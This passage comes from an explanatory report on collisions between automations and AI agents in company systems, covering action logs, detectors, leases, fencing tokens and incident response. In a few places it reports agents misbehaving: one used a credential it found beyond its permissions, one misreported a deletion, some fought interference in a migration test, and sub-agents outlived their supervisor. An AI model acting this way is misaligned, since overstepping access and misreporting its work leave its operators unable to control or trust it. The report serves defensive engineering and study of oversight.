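| Delays | 1.2% |
| Too few or too many resources for an application | 24.2% |
| Network problems for an application | 3.6% |
| System-wide failure | 3.2% |

In the system-wide failures, the cluster could no longer respond to changes or most of its services stopped. Critical failures include these as well as cases where services became unreachable. Of the experiments with critical failures, 51 percent had changed a field that records how objects in the cluster depend on each other. Such fields include labels, short pieces of text that controllers use to identify what belongs to them. In one case, a single changed bit in a label kept a controller from identifying its own programs. The controller treated them as missing and kept starting new ones until they crowded out the customers' applications.

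Although a bit-flip is not a collision, the controller would respond the same way if another team's automation had changed the label for a good reason, such as making names consistent. Barletta and colleagues cite a Reddit outage of more than five hours that began when a Kubernetes update changed machine labels. Labels that mean something to more than one team, such as "do not delete", therefore belong in the inventory as shared resources.

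The researchers also studied 81 published accounts of Kubernetes failures and could reproduce the failure pattern in 54 of them. In one account, a fault prevented machines from reporting that they were healthy. Google's autoscaler then deleted and recreated large numbers of them, even though they were running their applications correctly.

The percentages come from faults injected into a small cluster running artificial work, so they don't predict how often a company's cluster will fail. They are more useful for deciding where to test. In more than 85 percent of the experiments, the user who had requested the work received no error message, so a test that checked only for error messages would have missed most of the failures.

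### When the automation is an agent

The inventory lists what each automation reads and writes. For a script, this can be found by reading the code. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so what it can do depends on its permissions, not its stated task. The shop's migration agent is supposed to change tables, but if it has administrator access, it can also delete servers, change passwords and remove backups to free up space.

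An agent's permissions may be wider than the ones its owner assigned. The agent in the PocketOS incident used a token it found in an unrelated file. The inventory should therefore include every credential an agent can reach.

Listing everything an agent could do overstates the danger of collisions, because the agent will never attempt most of it, but listing only what its task involves understates the danger. A cautious company can use permissions to decide which pairs of automations need attention, then use the agents' tasks to judge which conflicts are likely. When permissions are broad, however, they don't narrow the list of pairs. If 10 of a company's 40 automations are agents with administrator access, all 345 pairs that include at least one of them need attention, whatever the agents' tasks.

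Narrower permissions shorten the list. In the shop, the number of pairs that share a resource changes as follows:

| Permissions | Pairs that share a resource |
|---|---|
| The migration agent has administrator access | 10 of 15 |
| The agent can change only tables | 8 of 15 |
| The agent can change only tables, and the cost cleaner can delete only servers in finance's own test account | 4 of 15 |

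The last restriction removes two of the three high-harm conflicts and the conflict among three automations, because the cleaner can no longer delete backups. The high-harm conflict between the autoscaler and the isolator remains because both need access to the website's servers. Finance also saves less under the restriction, since idle website servers and old backups stay until operations deletes them.

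Testing is harder too, because an agent may act differently each time it receives the same task. Suppose the migration agent, with administrator access, deletes a backup in one run out of a hundred. There is an 82 percent chance that twenty test runs would include no deletions. The company would need about 300 runs without a deletion to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. Even at a rate of 1 percent, an agent that runs 50 times a day would delete a backup every two days on average. The result applies only to the conditions and the model tested, so a new version of the model requires new tests.

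The company can use model checking without predicting what an agent will choose, by describing the agent as a process that may take any permitted action at any time. If an invariant holds in every state the checker can reach, it holds whatever the agent decides, as long as the model is accurate and the permissions work as described. With administrator access, the migration agent could break the rule about isolated servers by deleting one. If it can change only tables, no sequence of its actions can delete a server, so the company doesn't need 300 test runs to rule that out.

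## Detecting a collision in production and tracing its cause

Checks before deployment cover only the automations a company has listed and the conditions it has tested. A forgotten script, a new version of a model or an unusual load can still cause a collision, so the company also has to look for collisions while its automations run. The evidence is usually spread across several teams' records, so somebody has to combine it.

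### The shared action log

An *action log* records what each automation did, to which resource, when, on what evidence and for which owner. To reveal collisions, it must contain entries from every team in the order the events happened.

| Field | Content | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the automation acted, by a common clock | The order of events |
| Automation and owner | Includes the version of the script or model | Whom to ask |
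| Resource | One name that all teams use | Everything that touched the resource |
| Action and result | The value before and after | Reversals |
| Version | A number that rises each time the resource changes | The order of changes, even if clocks disagree |
| Evidence | What the automation read before acting, in which version | Decisions on outdated information |
| Trigger | The schedule, event or earlier action that started it | Chains |
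| Authority | The ticket, request or rule behind the action | Planned reversals |

Ordinary logs often leave out the evidence needed to trace a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had language models search the records for the step that caused each failure. Their best method found the right step in 30 percent of cases with complete records, and in 19 percent when they removed the inputs that the agents had received.

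Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request, reply and tool call. This required no change to the agents. A company can record its own agents the same way and get the actions of older scripts from the audit records of its databases and cloud provider. Neither method relies on an automation to report its own actions.

The invented case in which two agents each remove one of the last two replicas shows what a merged log adds.

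| Line | Time | Owner and automation | Action | Evidence or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Operations, update agent | Reads the replica list | Version 41: A and B are running |
| 2 | 14:02:20 | Finance, cost agent | Reads the replica list | Version 41: A and B are running |
| 3 | 14:02:50 | Operations, update agent | Removes A, using version 41 | Success; the list is now version 42 |
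| 4 | 14:03:10 | Finance, cost agent | Removes B, using version 41 | Success; the list is now version 43 |
| 5 | 14:03:15 | Support, website monitor | Raises an alarm | No replica answers |

Operations' log contains only lines 1 and 3, in which the agent counts two replicas and removes one. Finance's log contains lines 2 and 4 and looks just as normal. In the merged log, the cost agent uses version 41 after the update agent has created version 42.

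The version numbers also protect against inaccurate clocks. If finance's clock runs 30 seconds slow, line 4 is timestamped 14:02:40 and appears before line 3. An investigator who relied on the times alone would conclude that the operations agent had acted on outdated information.

Recording every read would produce a very large log, because automations read far more than they change. A company can save space by keeping only the reads that an automation used to make a change.

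### Why trace identifiers break

Engineers often follow a request through several programs with a *trace identifier*, a code that the first program creates. Each program that handles the request writes the code in its log and passes it on to the next. If a personnel agent asks an IT agent to grant a new employee access, both logs contain the same code, so one search finds all the entries.

A shared code can link the programs' work only if they send each other messages that can carry it. The security script that isolates a server never sends a message to finance's cost agent, so the script runs under one code and the cost agent's nightly run two weeks later has another. A search for either code finds only that program's work, which is complete and appears successful.

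Storing the code with the resource partly closes this gap. The update agent would attach its code to version 42 of the replica list, and any automation that later read that version would log the code with its evidence. An investigator could then trace from that automation back to the update agent.

Indirect effects are still hard to trace this way. The security script would attach its code to the server's network rules, but the cost agent reads processor use. To connect the two, the investigator needs an inventory that lists processor use among the things the script changes.

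### Four detectors

Repeated reversals are the easiest sign of a collision to look for. This pseudocode raises an alarm when different owners undo each other's changes to the same resource three times in a day:

```
WINDOW = 24 hours
LIMIT  = 3

for each change c in the action log, in order:
    p = the previous change to c.resource
    if p exists
       and c.owner is not p.owner
       and c.value_after equals p.value_before
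       and c.time - p.time <= WINDOW:
           add c.time to reversals[c.resource]
    remove times older than c.time - WINDOW
        from reversals[c.resource]
    if reversals[c.resource] holds at least LIMIT times:
        raise an alarm with c.resource, c.owner and p.owner
```

When opposing control loops switch a service between 16 and 32 servers, the second, third and fourth changes each restore an earlier value, so the detector raises an alarm on the fourth change. It misses a collision that happens only once, such as the deletion of the isolated server. It also misses a reversal if a third automation makes a change between the two opposing ones, or if the value returns only approximately. In SiliconANGLE, Vaccaro describes one agent that moves jobs from queue A to queue B while another moves them back. A queue's length will seldom return to exactly the same number, so the comparison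 needs some tolerance, but a wider tolerance produces more false alarms.

A detector for outdated versions compares what an automation read with what exists when it writes. It would flag line 4 of the example, but it has to check everything the automation read. If each replica had its own version number, B's number would not have changed before the cost agent removed B, so checking B alone would find nothing wrong. The detector also misses decisions based on current data, such as the cost agent's decision to delete the isolated server. It raises false alarms when the change was irrelevant to the decision, for example when someone had only added a label to replica A.

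An invariant detector repeatedly tests conditions the teams have agreed on, such as "the company has at least one restorable backup". It works without information about which automations are involved, but it misses violations of any condition nobody has written down. It can also raise the alarm too late to prevent damage, such as after a server has been deleted. A stricter limit sometimes gives earlier warning. When a new password stops the invented shop's backups, the last old backup disappears after 31 nights. A rule that the newest backup must be less than two days old would raise an alarm about four weeks before that.

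Unusual timing can reveal a connection that nobody has thought of. The detector looks for alarms in one team that follow another team's actions more often than chance would explain. Suppose support receives an alarm every four hours on average, at random moments. The chance that at least one comes within ten minutes after a given action is 1 − e^(−10/240), or about 4 percent. If finance's agent acted 20 times last month, we would expect alarms that soon after fewer than one of its actions on average, so seeing them after eight would be a strong hint that the two are connected.

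Timing is little help with a collision that happens once or takes two weeks to do harm. Two automations can also appear connected only because both respond to the end of the month. And a company that checks 40 automations against 40 kinds of alarm compares 1,600 pairs. If its threshold is exceeded by chance once in a thousand comparisons, it will get one or two false matches on average each time it runs the analysis.

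| Invented case | Reversals | Outdated version | Invariant | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers swing between 16 and 32 | Yes | No | Only with a limit on how often the number may change | Only if the swing raises alarms |
| Two agents remove the last two replicas | No | Yes | Yes, after the second removal | No |
| The cost agent deletes an isolated server | No | No | Yes, after the deletion | No |
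| A new password stops the backups | No | No | Yes, and early if the rule limits the newest backup's age | Only if the failures raise alarms and recur |
| Cents become dollars | No | Only if the pricing agent logs which column description it used | Only if the rule takes costs from another source, such as invoices | No |

### Why most alarms are false

Collisions are rare compared with harmless interactions, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that on an average day, different owners touch the same resource in 10,000 pairs of actions, and 5 of those pairs are collisions. A detector that catches 95 percent of the collisions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other pairs would raise about 105 alerts a day, of which about 5 would be real collisions.

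| | Pairs a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 5 | 4.75 |
| Harmless pairs | 9,995 | 99.95 |

Fewer than 5 of the roughly 105 alarms a day are real, so the detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real, is 4.75 / 104.7, or about 4.5 percent. If each alarm takes fifteen minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes 26 hours of work a day, and the staff will probably start to ignore them.

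Catching more collisions hardly improves precision, which would be only 4.8 percent even if the detector caught all five. Flagging only 0.1 percent of the harmless pairs instead would raise precision to 32 percent.

A second signal can have a similar effect. Suppose another detector catches 90 percent of collisions and flags 2 percent of harmless pairs, and the company investigates only the pairs that both detectors flag. About 4.3 collisions and 2 harmless pairs remain each day, so precision is 68 percent. The same result follows from multiplying the odds of a collision by each detector's ratio of true to false flags:

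(5 / 9,995) × (0.95 / 0.01) × (0.90 / 0.02) ≈ 2.1

Odds of 2.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 68 percent. The company now has fewer false alarms, but it catches 85.5 percent of collisions instead of 95 percent.

The calculation assumes that the detectors err independently, so when one wrongly flags a harmless pair or misses a collision, the other is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. Planned maintenance could easily break this assumption, because it causes both reversals and alarms. If half of the first detector's false flags also set off the second, about 50 remain and precision falls to 8 percent. Two signals from different sources, such as the action log and customers' complaints, are more likely to be independent than two calculations from the same log.

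Language models that monitor agents have the same problem. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), five models watched recorded runs of agents that handled refunds and stock in a simulated online shop. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 of 62 runs that were going to fail and in 2 of 25 that were going to succeed. At those rates, if only 5 runs in 10,000 were going to fail, it would intervene needlessly about 800 times and usefully fewer than 5 times. The lowest rate of needless intervention among the five models, 1 in 25 successful runs, would still mean about 400 needless interventions. Twenty-five runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the needless interventions did almost no harm in this test, but a company would still have to pay for them.

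A company can also adjust its detectors to the number of alarms its staff can investigate. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent failures, tests live prediction under a limit on false alarms.

### Wikipedia's bots and the meaning of a reversal

Wikipedia keeps every edit, along with its time, its author and usually a comment on its purpose. Most companies lack this kind of record. Bots, which are programs that volunteers run to correct links, remove vandalism and do other routine work, are a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors but make a significant share of the edits. Two research teams have used this record to study whether bots conflict with each other and reached very different conclusions.

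*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2016) counted reverts, edits that undo someone else's work by restoring an earlier version of an article, on 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while each human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average bot was also much more active than the average person, and a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts. Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The paper concluded that well-meant bots can continually undo each other's work, probably because their owners have no formal way to coordinate.

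Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis with 924,945 reverts between bots in seven editions from 2001 to 2016. They read the discussions behind individual cases, then sorted the reverts on articles by more than 60 patterns in the bots' comments and checked random samples by hand. They estimated that about 0.5 percent of the article reverts, and at most 4 percent, were real conflicts.

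Most of the rest was maintenance. For example, an editor changed the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and another editor later changed it back. After each change, a bot updated an old link to point to the current title. The second update restored the earlier text, so it counted as a revert, although both bots were doing the same job with the same code.

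A reversal detector that requires fast and repeated reversals may still raise mostly false alarms. Geiger and Halfaker used a similar filter, keeping only reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and belonged to a pair of bots with more than one revert on the same page. Their figures show that about 30,600 reverts passed, but only 3,007 of them, or 10 percent, were known fights, had the word "revert" in the comment or fitted no known category. If a detector had used this filter, about nine in ten of its alerts would have been false.

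The purpose of each edit distinguished routine work from conflict better than its timing did, so the action log needs a field for what authorized each edit. If the entries for an edit and its reversal cite the same planned change, a detector can ignore the reversal.

Some of the fights were real, including a documented collision between two conventional automations, FrescoBot and Mathbot. FrescoBot shortened links that repeated their own text, and Mathbot's daily update restored the long form. Each bot did what its owner intended, and the owners didn't disagree about the links. The fight lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts before anyone noticed. FrescoBot ran only every month or two, and Mathbot reversed its changes at the next daily update, so the pseudocode's one-day window would have counted one reversal at a time and never raised an alarm. A window of several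 months would have caught the fight but also much more routine work.

Geiger and Halfaker had each taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. This gave them knowledge the first team lacked, but perhaps also a reason to defend how Wikipedia manages bots. They published their data and code so others could check the classification.

### When observers disagree about health

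The action log and the invariants are only as good as the measurements behind them. *Gray Failure*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues, describes Microsoft's experience with partial faults in large cloud systems. A key feature of these faults is *differential observability*, which means that the system's failure detectors may register no problem while the applications that depend on the system are having trouble. The paper recommends reducing the differences in what each component treats as a failure.

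Suppose a website's database has run out of connections, so customers can't place orders. The health check still passes because it requests a page that doesn't need the database, so the autoscaler leaves the servers alone. A support agent that measures failed orders treats the same servers as broken and restarts them, which creates a burst of new connections. Each automation acts correctly on its own measurement.

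Disagreement can also run the other way, as when an isolated server fails its health checks while running exactly as security intended.

A company can record several measurements of the same service, such as passed health checks and completed orders, and raise an alarm when they disagree for longer than usual. In the example, 100 percent of the checks would pass while the share of completed orders fell. People couldn't tell from the alarm which measurement was right, but they would know not to rely on either one alone.

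### Replay and counterfactual tests

After a failure, an investigator can start from the damaged resource and work backwards. The log records who last changed it, what evidence they used and who wrote that evidence. This produces a list of possible causes, but an action can come before a failure without contributing to it.

A *counterfactual test* asks whether the failure would still have happened if one action had been different. The team restores an earlier state in a copy of the systems, removes or changes the action and lets everything else run again. A suspected collision between two automations needs four runs. For the isolated server, they would give these results:

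| Security isolates the server | The cost agent runs | The server is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

The server is lost only when both automations act, which is the pattern of a collision. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that reruns single steps of an agent's work and divides responsibility among steps that interact. The tool estimates *Shapley values*, which average how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. If security's script is introduced first, the cost agent adds the whole loss, and if the cost agent is introduced first, the script does, so each receives half. These shares measure contribution, so they don't settle which team should change its rule.

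Replay is harder with language-model agents because the same agent may act differently the second time. If a rerun succeeds, the correction may have helped or the agent may have succeeded by chance. Canale and Soulis controlled for this when they gave 13 models 62 failed runs from their simulated shop and asked them to name one step in each run and supply a better action. The original agent then continued five times from the corrected step and, as a placebo, five times from the same step with its original action. Each model's score was the difference in success rates.

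In the placebo test, which repeated the agent's original action at randomly chosen steps, 28 percent of the continuations still succeeded. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate 51 percentage points above the placebo's, but its lead over the other models was too small to be statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

In one run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Nine models each supplied a corrected email. In replays with these corrections, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one with the original action. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent failed all five attempts with that change, but succeeded in three with the original refund. Without the replays, Gemini's diagnosis might also have looked plausible.

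Canale and Soulis could restore every earlier state exactly because their shop was a simulation. A company can rarely do this for all its systems, but it can run a smaller test with only the evidence in the action log and the same version of the agent. The team gives the cost agent its recorded input with one change, such as one replica instead of two, and repeats the request several times. If the agent usually stops, the outdated count probably mattered, but if it still removes B, the team has found a different fault.

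### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of why it acted may not match what determined the action, because a language model generates the explanation when someone asks, from the text available to it at that moment. An agent can also be wrong about what it did. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash reported that it had deleted a secret that was still on the email provider's server.

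Even a simple script can leave a misleading explanation of what it did. In July 2016, as Geiger and Halfaker describe, a bug made the Wikipedia bot CyberBot II delete parts of references that it should have repaired. Another bot, AnomieBOT, restored them. The two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on a single page. CyberBot II kept labeling its edits "Rescuing 1 sources" because its owner had written that comment for the intended task. An investigator who sorted the edits by comment would have classified the deletions as repairs.

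An agent's explanation can still suggest what to test. If the cost agent writes that it removed B because two replicas were running, the team can change the replica count and rerun the decision. The explanation is weaker evidence than the recorded changes to the resource, which show what happened, or the rerun, which can help show why.

### How accurately models find the responsible agent

Several research teams have tested whether language models can read the record of a failed run and name the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Chen and colleagues used fuller records than Zhang and Yin's team and, in one version of their test, let the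 models rerun parts of the work.

| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The rows come from different sets of failures, so they don't measure progress over time. Chen and colleagues' figures are for a model that was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with complete records fell to 59.1 percent for identifying the agent and 26.1 percent for identifying the step. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies.

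Higher scores in later tests should be read with caution. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the Who&When Pro benchmark was built by adding an error to successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases that then failed. This makes the cause certain, but the added errors can leave traces that natural ones would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from one agent system. Three general-purpose models found the faulty step in 56 to 59 percent of them. A simple program found it in every run by looking only at the wording of each step, without checking whether the step contradicted anything else.

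Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels also scored almost 100 percent, but they had learned to locate the error by where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the researchers added reasoning after that point, their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes as a minimum standard that a method should beat rules that always name the first, middle or last step without reading the record. A company buying a diagnostic tool could ask for the same comparison, preferably on failures from its own systems.

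A model that diagnoses failed runs accurately also isn't guaranteed to give useful warnings during a run. Canale and Soulis tested four models on both tasks, using the same 62 failing runs. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45 points when it knew that a run had failed, but by only 31 when it had to decide during the run whether to intervene. The other three models showed no clear difference between the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early and told the agent to look something up, so the agent could still make its mistake later. A diagnosis can also change when it is repeated. When another model, GPT-6 Luna, diagnosed every run a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 percent of cases.

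All of these benchmarks use agents that work on one task, so their idea of a responsible agent doesn't fit a collision well. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the two-replica case, cancelling either removal would have kept the service running. If both removals count as mistakes, the rule selects the operations agent, which acted 20 seconds earlier, even though its information was still current; if neither does, the rule selects no agent. An investigator who uses a language model should therefore ask it for combinations of actions that could have caused the failure, then test each combination with the four runs.

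## Stopping a collision, preventing the next and deciding who is responsible

Finding the cause of a collision can take days, and the automations involved may repeat the damage the next time they run. A company therefore has to stop a collision before fully understanding it.

### The order of response

A workable response has four steps:

1. Pause every automation that writes to the damaged resource.
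2. Preserve the logs.
3. Restore the last good state.
4. Restart the automations one at a time.

In the invented case of the 15-cent price, the damage is in the price list and in the unit_cost column, which the prices depend on. The pricing agent writes the list and the cleaning agent writes the column, so the company pauses both. Someone copies the action log and the agents' recorded inputs before routine deletion removes them. The data team then restores the column and its description to the previous evening's version. The pricing agent restarts first, and the sales team checks that the part costs $15.00 again. The cleaning agent stays paused until its instructions exclude unit_cost, because otherwise it would convert the column again.

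If the data team restored the column while the cleaning agent was still running, the agent could undo the repair. If both agents restarted together and the price went wrong again, it would be harder to tell why. Restoring the data also can't reverse effects outside the company, such as orders that customers have already placed at 15 cents.

Shutting an agent down can erase the working text that shows what it had read, so it is usually better to leave it running and withdraw its permission to make changes. This restriction has to cover every credential the agent can reach, since the agent may try to get around lost access. It also has to cover any sub-agents it has started. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn that these sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after their supervisor stops. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass to every sub-agent and that each agent stop by itself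 after a set time.

The controls for pausing automations should not depend on the systems that might fail. During the 2025 AWS outage, many customers had trouble signing in to the AWS management console for about an hour and a half. A company that could pause its automations only through that console might have been unable to pause them. AWS engineers also had to repair important internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

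### When pausing does harm

Some automations protect the company, so pausing them creates a new risk. The risk of pausing varies widely among the invented online shop's six automations.

| Paused automation | Possible harm | What people can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | The website can't grow on a busy day | Set a generous fixed number of servers |
| Cost cleaner | The company pays for unused servers | Nothing urgent |
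| Security isolator | An intruder stays connected | Have someone on duty isolate servers by hand |
| Credential rotator | A stolen password works for longer | Change important passwords by hand |
| Backup job | The newest data has no backup | Make a backup by hand and pause the cost cleaner too |
| Schema-migration agent | A table is left half changed | Let the agent reach the end of a step first |

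The backup job and the cost cleaner have to stop together. If only the backup job stopped, the cleaner would delete the last old backup, as it does after the password change.

AWS accepted a risk of this kind during its outage. Engineers turned off the automatic shifting of traffic between zones for four and a half hours. During that time, a zone that really failed would have kept receiving traffic unless a person intervened.

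Slowing an automation is milder than pausing it. AWS limited requests for new servers during the recovery and started to relax the limits at 11:23 a.m., more than two hours before the service fully recovered. The limits protected the overloaded systems, but some customers' requests failed with a "request limit exceeded" error as a result.

### One writer, leases and version checks

The simplest way to prevent a repeat is to let only one automation change a resource and have all others send their requests to it. In the case of the two replicas, that automation would grant the first removal and refuse the second. However, every request then waits in one queue, and all changes stop if the automation fails. It can also make the wrong decision when it lacks information. For example, an automation that handles all server deletions would still delete the isolated server if security had not notified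 it of the investigation.

When several automations need to write to the same resource, they can take turns using a *lease*, an exclusive permission that expires unless its holder renews it. The expiry stops a crashed holder from blocking everyone else indefinitely, but a good length is hard to choose. A crash can block the resource for up to an hour with a one-hour lease, but with a one-minute lease, an agent that waits 90 seconds for its language model will lose the lease while it is still working and may write after another automation has taken over.

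A last check before writing doesn't solve this problem. Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking* that a program can stall between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write after it is sent. He cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. According to the documentation for etcd, a data store that can issue leases, leases also depend on the clocks of both sides and can therefore expire falsely.

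Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the lease. Kleppmann distinguishes leases that avoid duplicate work from leases that keep data correct. A simple lease is good enough for avoiding duplicate work, because a failure may just mean that a customer receives the same email twice. If a lease that keeps data correct fails, the company may lose data.

A *version check* avoids the need for leases. The automation sends its change with a condition such as "only if the replica list is still at version 41", and the resource checks the version and writes the change in a single step. The cost agent would fail to remove replica B because the list had reached version 42, and it would have to reread the list and reconsider.

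A script can repeat the work quickly, but an agent can take hours. If other processes change the resource once every ten minutes on average, as in the earlier calculation, an agent that needs twenty minutes finishes before the next change only e^(−2) ≈ 13.5 percent of the time. It needs 7.4 attempts on average, or almost two and a half hours. If the version number also rises with irrelevant changes, such as a new label, the agent repeats work unnecessarily.

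### Fencing tokens and the AWS outage

A *fencing token* makes a lease safe even when its holder stalls. The token is a number that increases each time someone receives permission to write, and the writer sends it with each change.

1. Writer 7 receives permission, together with the number 7, and then stalls.
2. Its lease expires, and writer 8 receives permission with the number 8.
3. Writer 8 makes its change, and the resource records 8 as the highest number so far.
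4. Writer 7 resumes and sends its change with the number 7.
5. The resource compares 7 with 8 and refuses the change.

The check works even if writer 7 has not detected that its lease has expired, and it does not depend on accurate clocks. But it can fail if writer 8 has read the resource and not yet written to it. The resource has not received the number 8, so it accepts a late change from writer 7, which writer 8 then overwrites with a result based on the old data. Kleppmann advises using tokens for all access to the resource. If writer 8 sends its number when it reads, the resource can reject writer 7's requests from then on.

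The resource itself has to refuse the change. Hazelcast, a supplier of data software, offers a lock that issues these numbers, but according to its documentation, the service receiving the change has to check them. Many cloud services and business applications can't do this. A company can put a small program in front of them to check the numbers, but an automation with direct access can bypass it.

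Kleppmann made the argument while criticising Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database that does not issue a rising number. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), published a reply the next day. Kleppmann conceded that antirez had made some good points but stood by his own conclusions.

A fencing token would have stopped one step of the AWS outage, when a delayed Enactor overwrote a newer DNS plan with an older one. Suppose the delayed Enactor had plan 7 and the other had plan 60. If DynamoDB's main endpoint had recorded 60 and rejected anything lower, plan 7 would never have gone live, and the clean-up would have deleted a plan that was not in use.

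The number would have had to come from the plan, not the lock. DynamoDB already had a lock on each endpoint, and the delayed Enactor obtained the main endpoint's lock after the other Enactor had finished there. If the number had been issued with the lock, the delayed Enactor would have had the higher one, even though its plan was older. One drawback of numbering plans is that engineers who want to return to, say, plan 7 have to reissue its contents under a higher number, such as 61.

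Deletion needs a separate check, because a token shows that the writer is up to date but not that the plan being deleted is unused. Suppose a smaller endpoint had missed the update and was still using plan 7. The clean-up ran on behalf of the Enactor with the newest plan, so its token would be valid, and it would delete plan 7 and leave that endpoint without addresses. To prevent this, the clean-up would have to confirm that no endpoint uses the plan and delete it in the same step, since an endpoint might otherwise start using it in between.

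The cost agent that deleted the isolated server also had current information, so neither a token nor a version check would have stopped it. It needed to check whether anyone had reserved the server. It could also have made the deletion reversible by switching the server off and keeping a copy of its disk for 90 days. Finance would have saved most of the money, and the investigator would have lost only what was in the server's memory.

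### Field ownership in Kubernetes

Kubernetes lets several automations share one object, as its *Server-Side Apply* documentation describes. It records an owner, called a manager, for each field of the object, such as a label or the number of copies of an application. If an automation tries to apply a different value to a field that another one manages, Kubernetes rejects the change and reports the conflict. The automation can then force its value and become the sole manager, give up its claim to the field, or accept the existing value and share management of the field.

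Strimzi, which runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, adopted field ownership to avoid conflicts with other programs (Strimzi, 2026). It used to rebuild each object completely from its own settings. Another program, Kyverno, can add a note to every object in a cluster to record the rules it has applied. Strimzi would erase the note, Kyverno would add it again, and the two could continue in a loop. Strimzi (2026) documents this kind of collision between conventional automations but doesn't describe a particular outage. With field ownership, Strimzi changes only its own fields, so the note survives. In January 2026, Strimzi's support for field ownership was still at an early stage and covered five kinds of object.

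Handing over a field can itself cause a race condition. Suppose a team has set an application to three copies and wants an autoscaler to manage the number. If the team deletes the number from its settings before the autoscaler has written one, Kubernetes defaults to one copy, which may be too few. The documentation recommends leaving the number in place until the autoscaler writes to the field and the team gets a conflict. The team can then safely delete it.

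The protection has large gaps. It applies only to automations that use this way of making changes, because an ordinary update never fails because of a conflict. Kubernetes also strongly recommends that controllers always force their values on the objects they own, since they may be unable to resolve a conflict. Strimzi first tries without force and, if there is a conflict, logs it and forces its value. If two controllers claimed the same field and followed this advice, they would overwrite each other indefinitely, though both would at least appear in the log.

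Field ownership also can't protect a condition that spans several objects, such as "at least one replica exists", and it can't detect indirect effects, such as the security script's effect on processor use.

### Priorities, announcements, limits and a coordinator

The remaining methods depend less on the resource and more on agreements between teams.

| Method | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
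| Priority rule, such as "preserving evidence comes before saving money" | Managers have to agree on the order | An automation can't give way to a claim it doesn't detect |
| Declared intention, such as "this server will be deleted on Friday" | Each change waits for objections | The affected team misses the announcement, and its silence looks like consent |
| Rate limit, such as five deletions a night | Urgent work slows down too | A single action can do all the harm |
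| Central coordinator that approves every change | Every automation waits for it, and someone has to maintain it | When it breaks down, work either stops or continues unchecked |

A rate limit works best against mistakes that affect many things at once. If a new security practice makes 300 servers look idle, a cost agent limited to five deletions a night would need 60 nights to delete them all, which gives someone time to notice. But the server that holds the evidence could be among the first five deleted.

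A coordinator can also fail by returning wrong data. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal source of account data if requests to it failed. During the outage, the requests succeeded but returned invalid data, so the bypass didn't take effect and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

For the isolated server, a combination of methods would work better than any single one. Security's script would place a *hold* on the server when it isolates it. A priority rule would put holds ahead of savings, and the cloud account would block any request to delete a held server, whichever automation sends it. Finance wouldn't need to know anything about investigations. The main weakness is that people forget to remove holds, so each one needs a named owner and a review date. Otherwise, finance ends up paying for servers that nobody is investigating.

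### When an agent meets unexpected interference

No company can anticipate every conflict, so agents also need a general rule. A suitable one is that when an agent sees signs of interference, such as lost access, a reversed change or a process that keeps stopping, it should stop, identify the other owner and ask.

Stopping means making no further changes to the disputed resource and leaving it in a usable state. An agent halfway through a change to a table should complete or reverse the current step before stopping. To identify the other owner, the agent needs read access to the action log or to a record such as Kubernetes' list of managers. It should then ask a person what to do, because two agents might agree on a compromise that suits neither owner. A useful question includes what changed, who changed it, what the agent was about to do and what will happen if nobody answers.

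Reid and colleagues similarly recommend instructing or training agents to ask for clarification instead of resolving an ambiguity silently. Agents need explicit instructions to do this, because those in Anthropic's migration test treated interference as obstruction and fought it.

The rule causes delays, especially outside office hours. If people are available for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, 76 percent of questions that arise at random moments will have to wait. Keeping one person reachable at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. Few companies would pay for this in every department. They could limit round-the-clock cover to the owners of automations that protect the company or can do permanent harm, and name a deputy with authority to decide for the rest.

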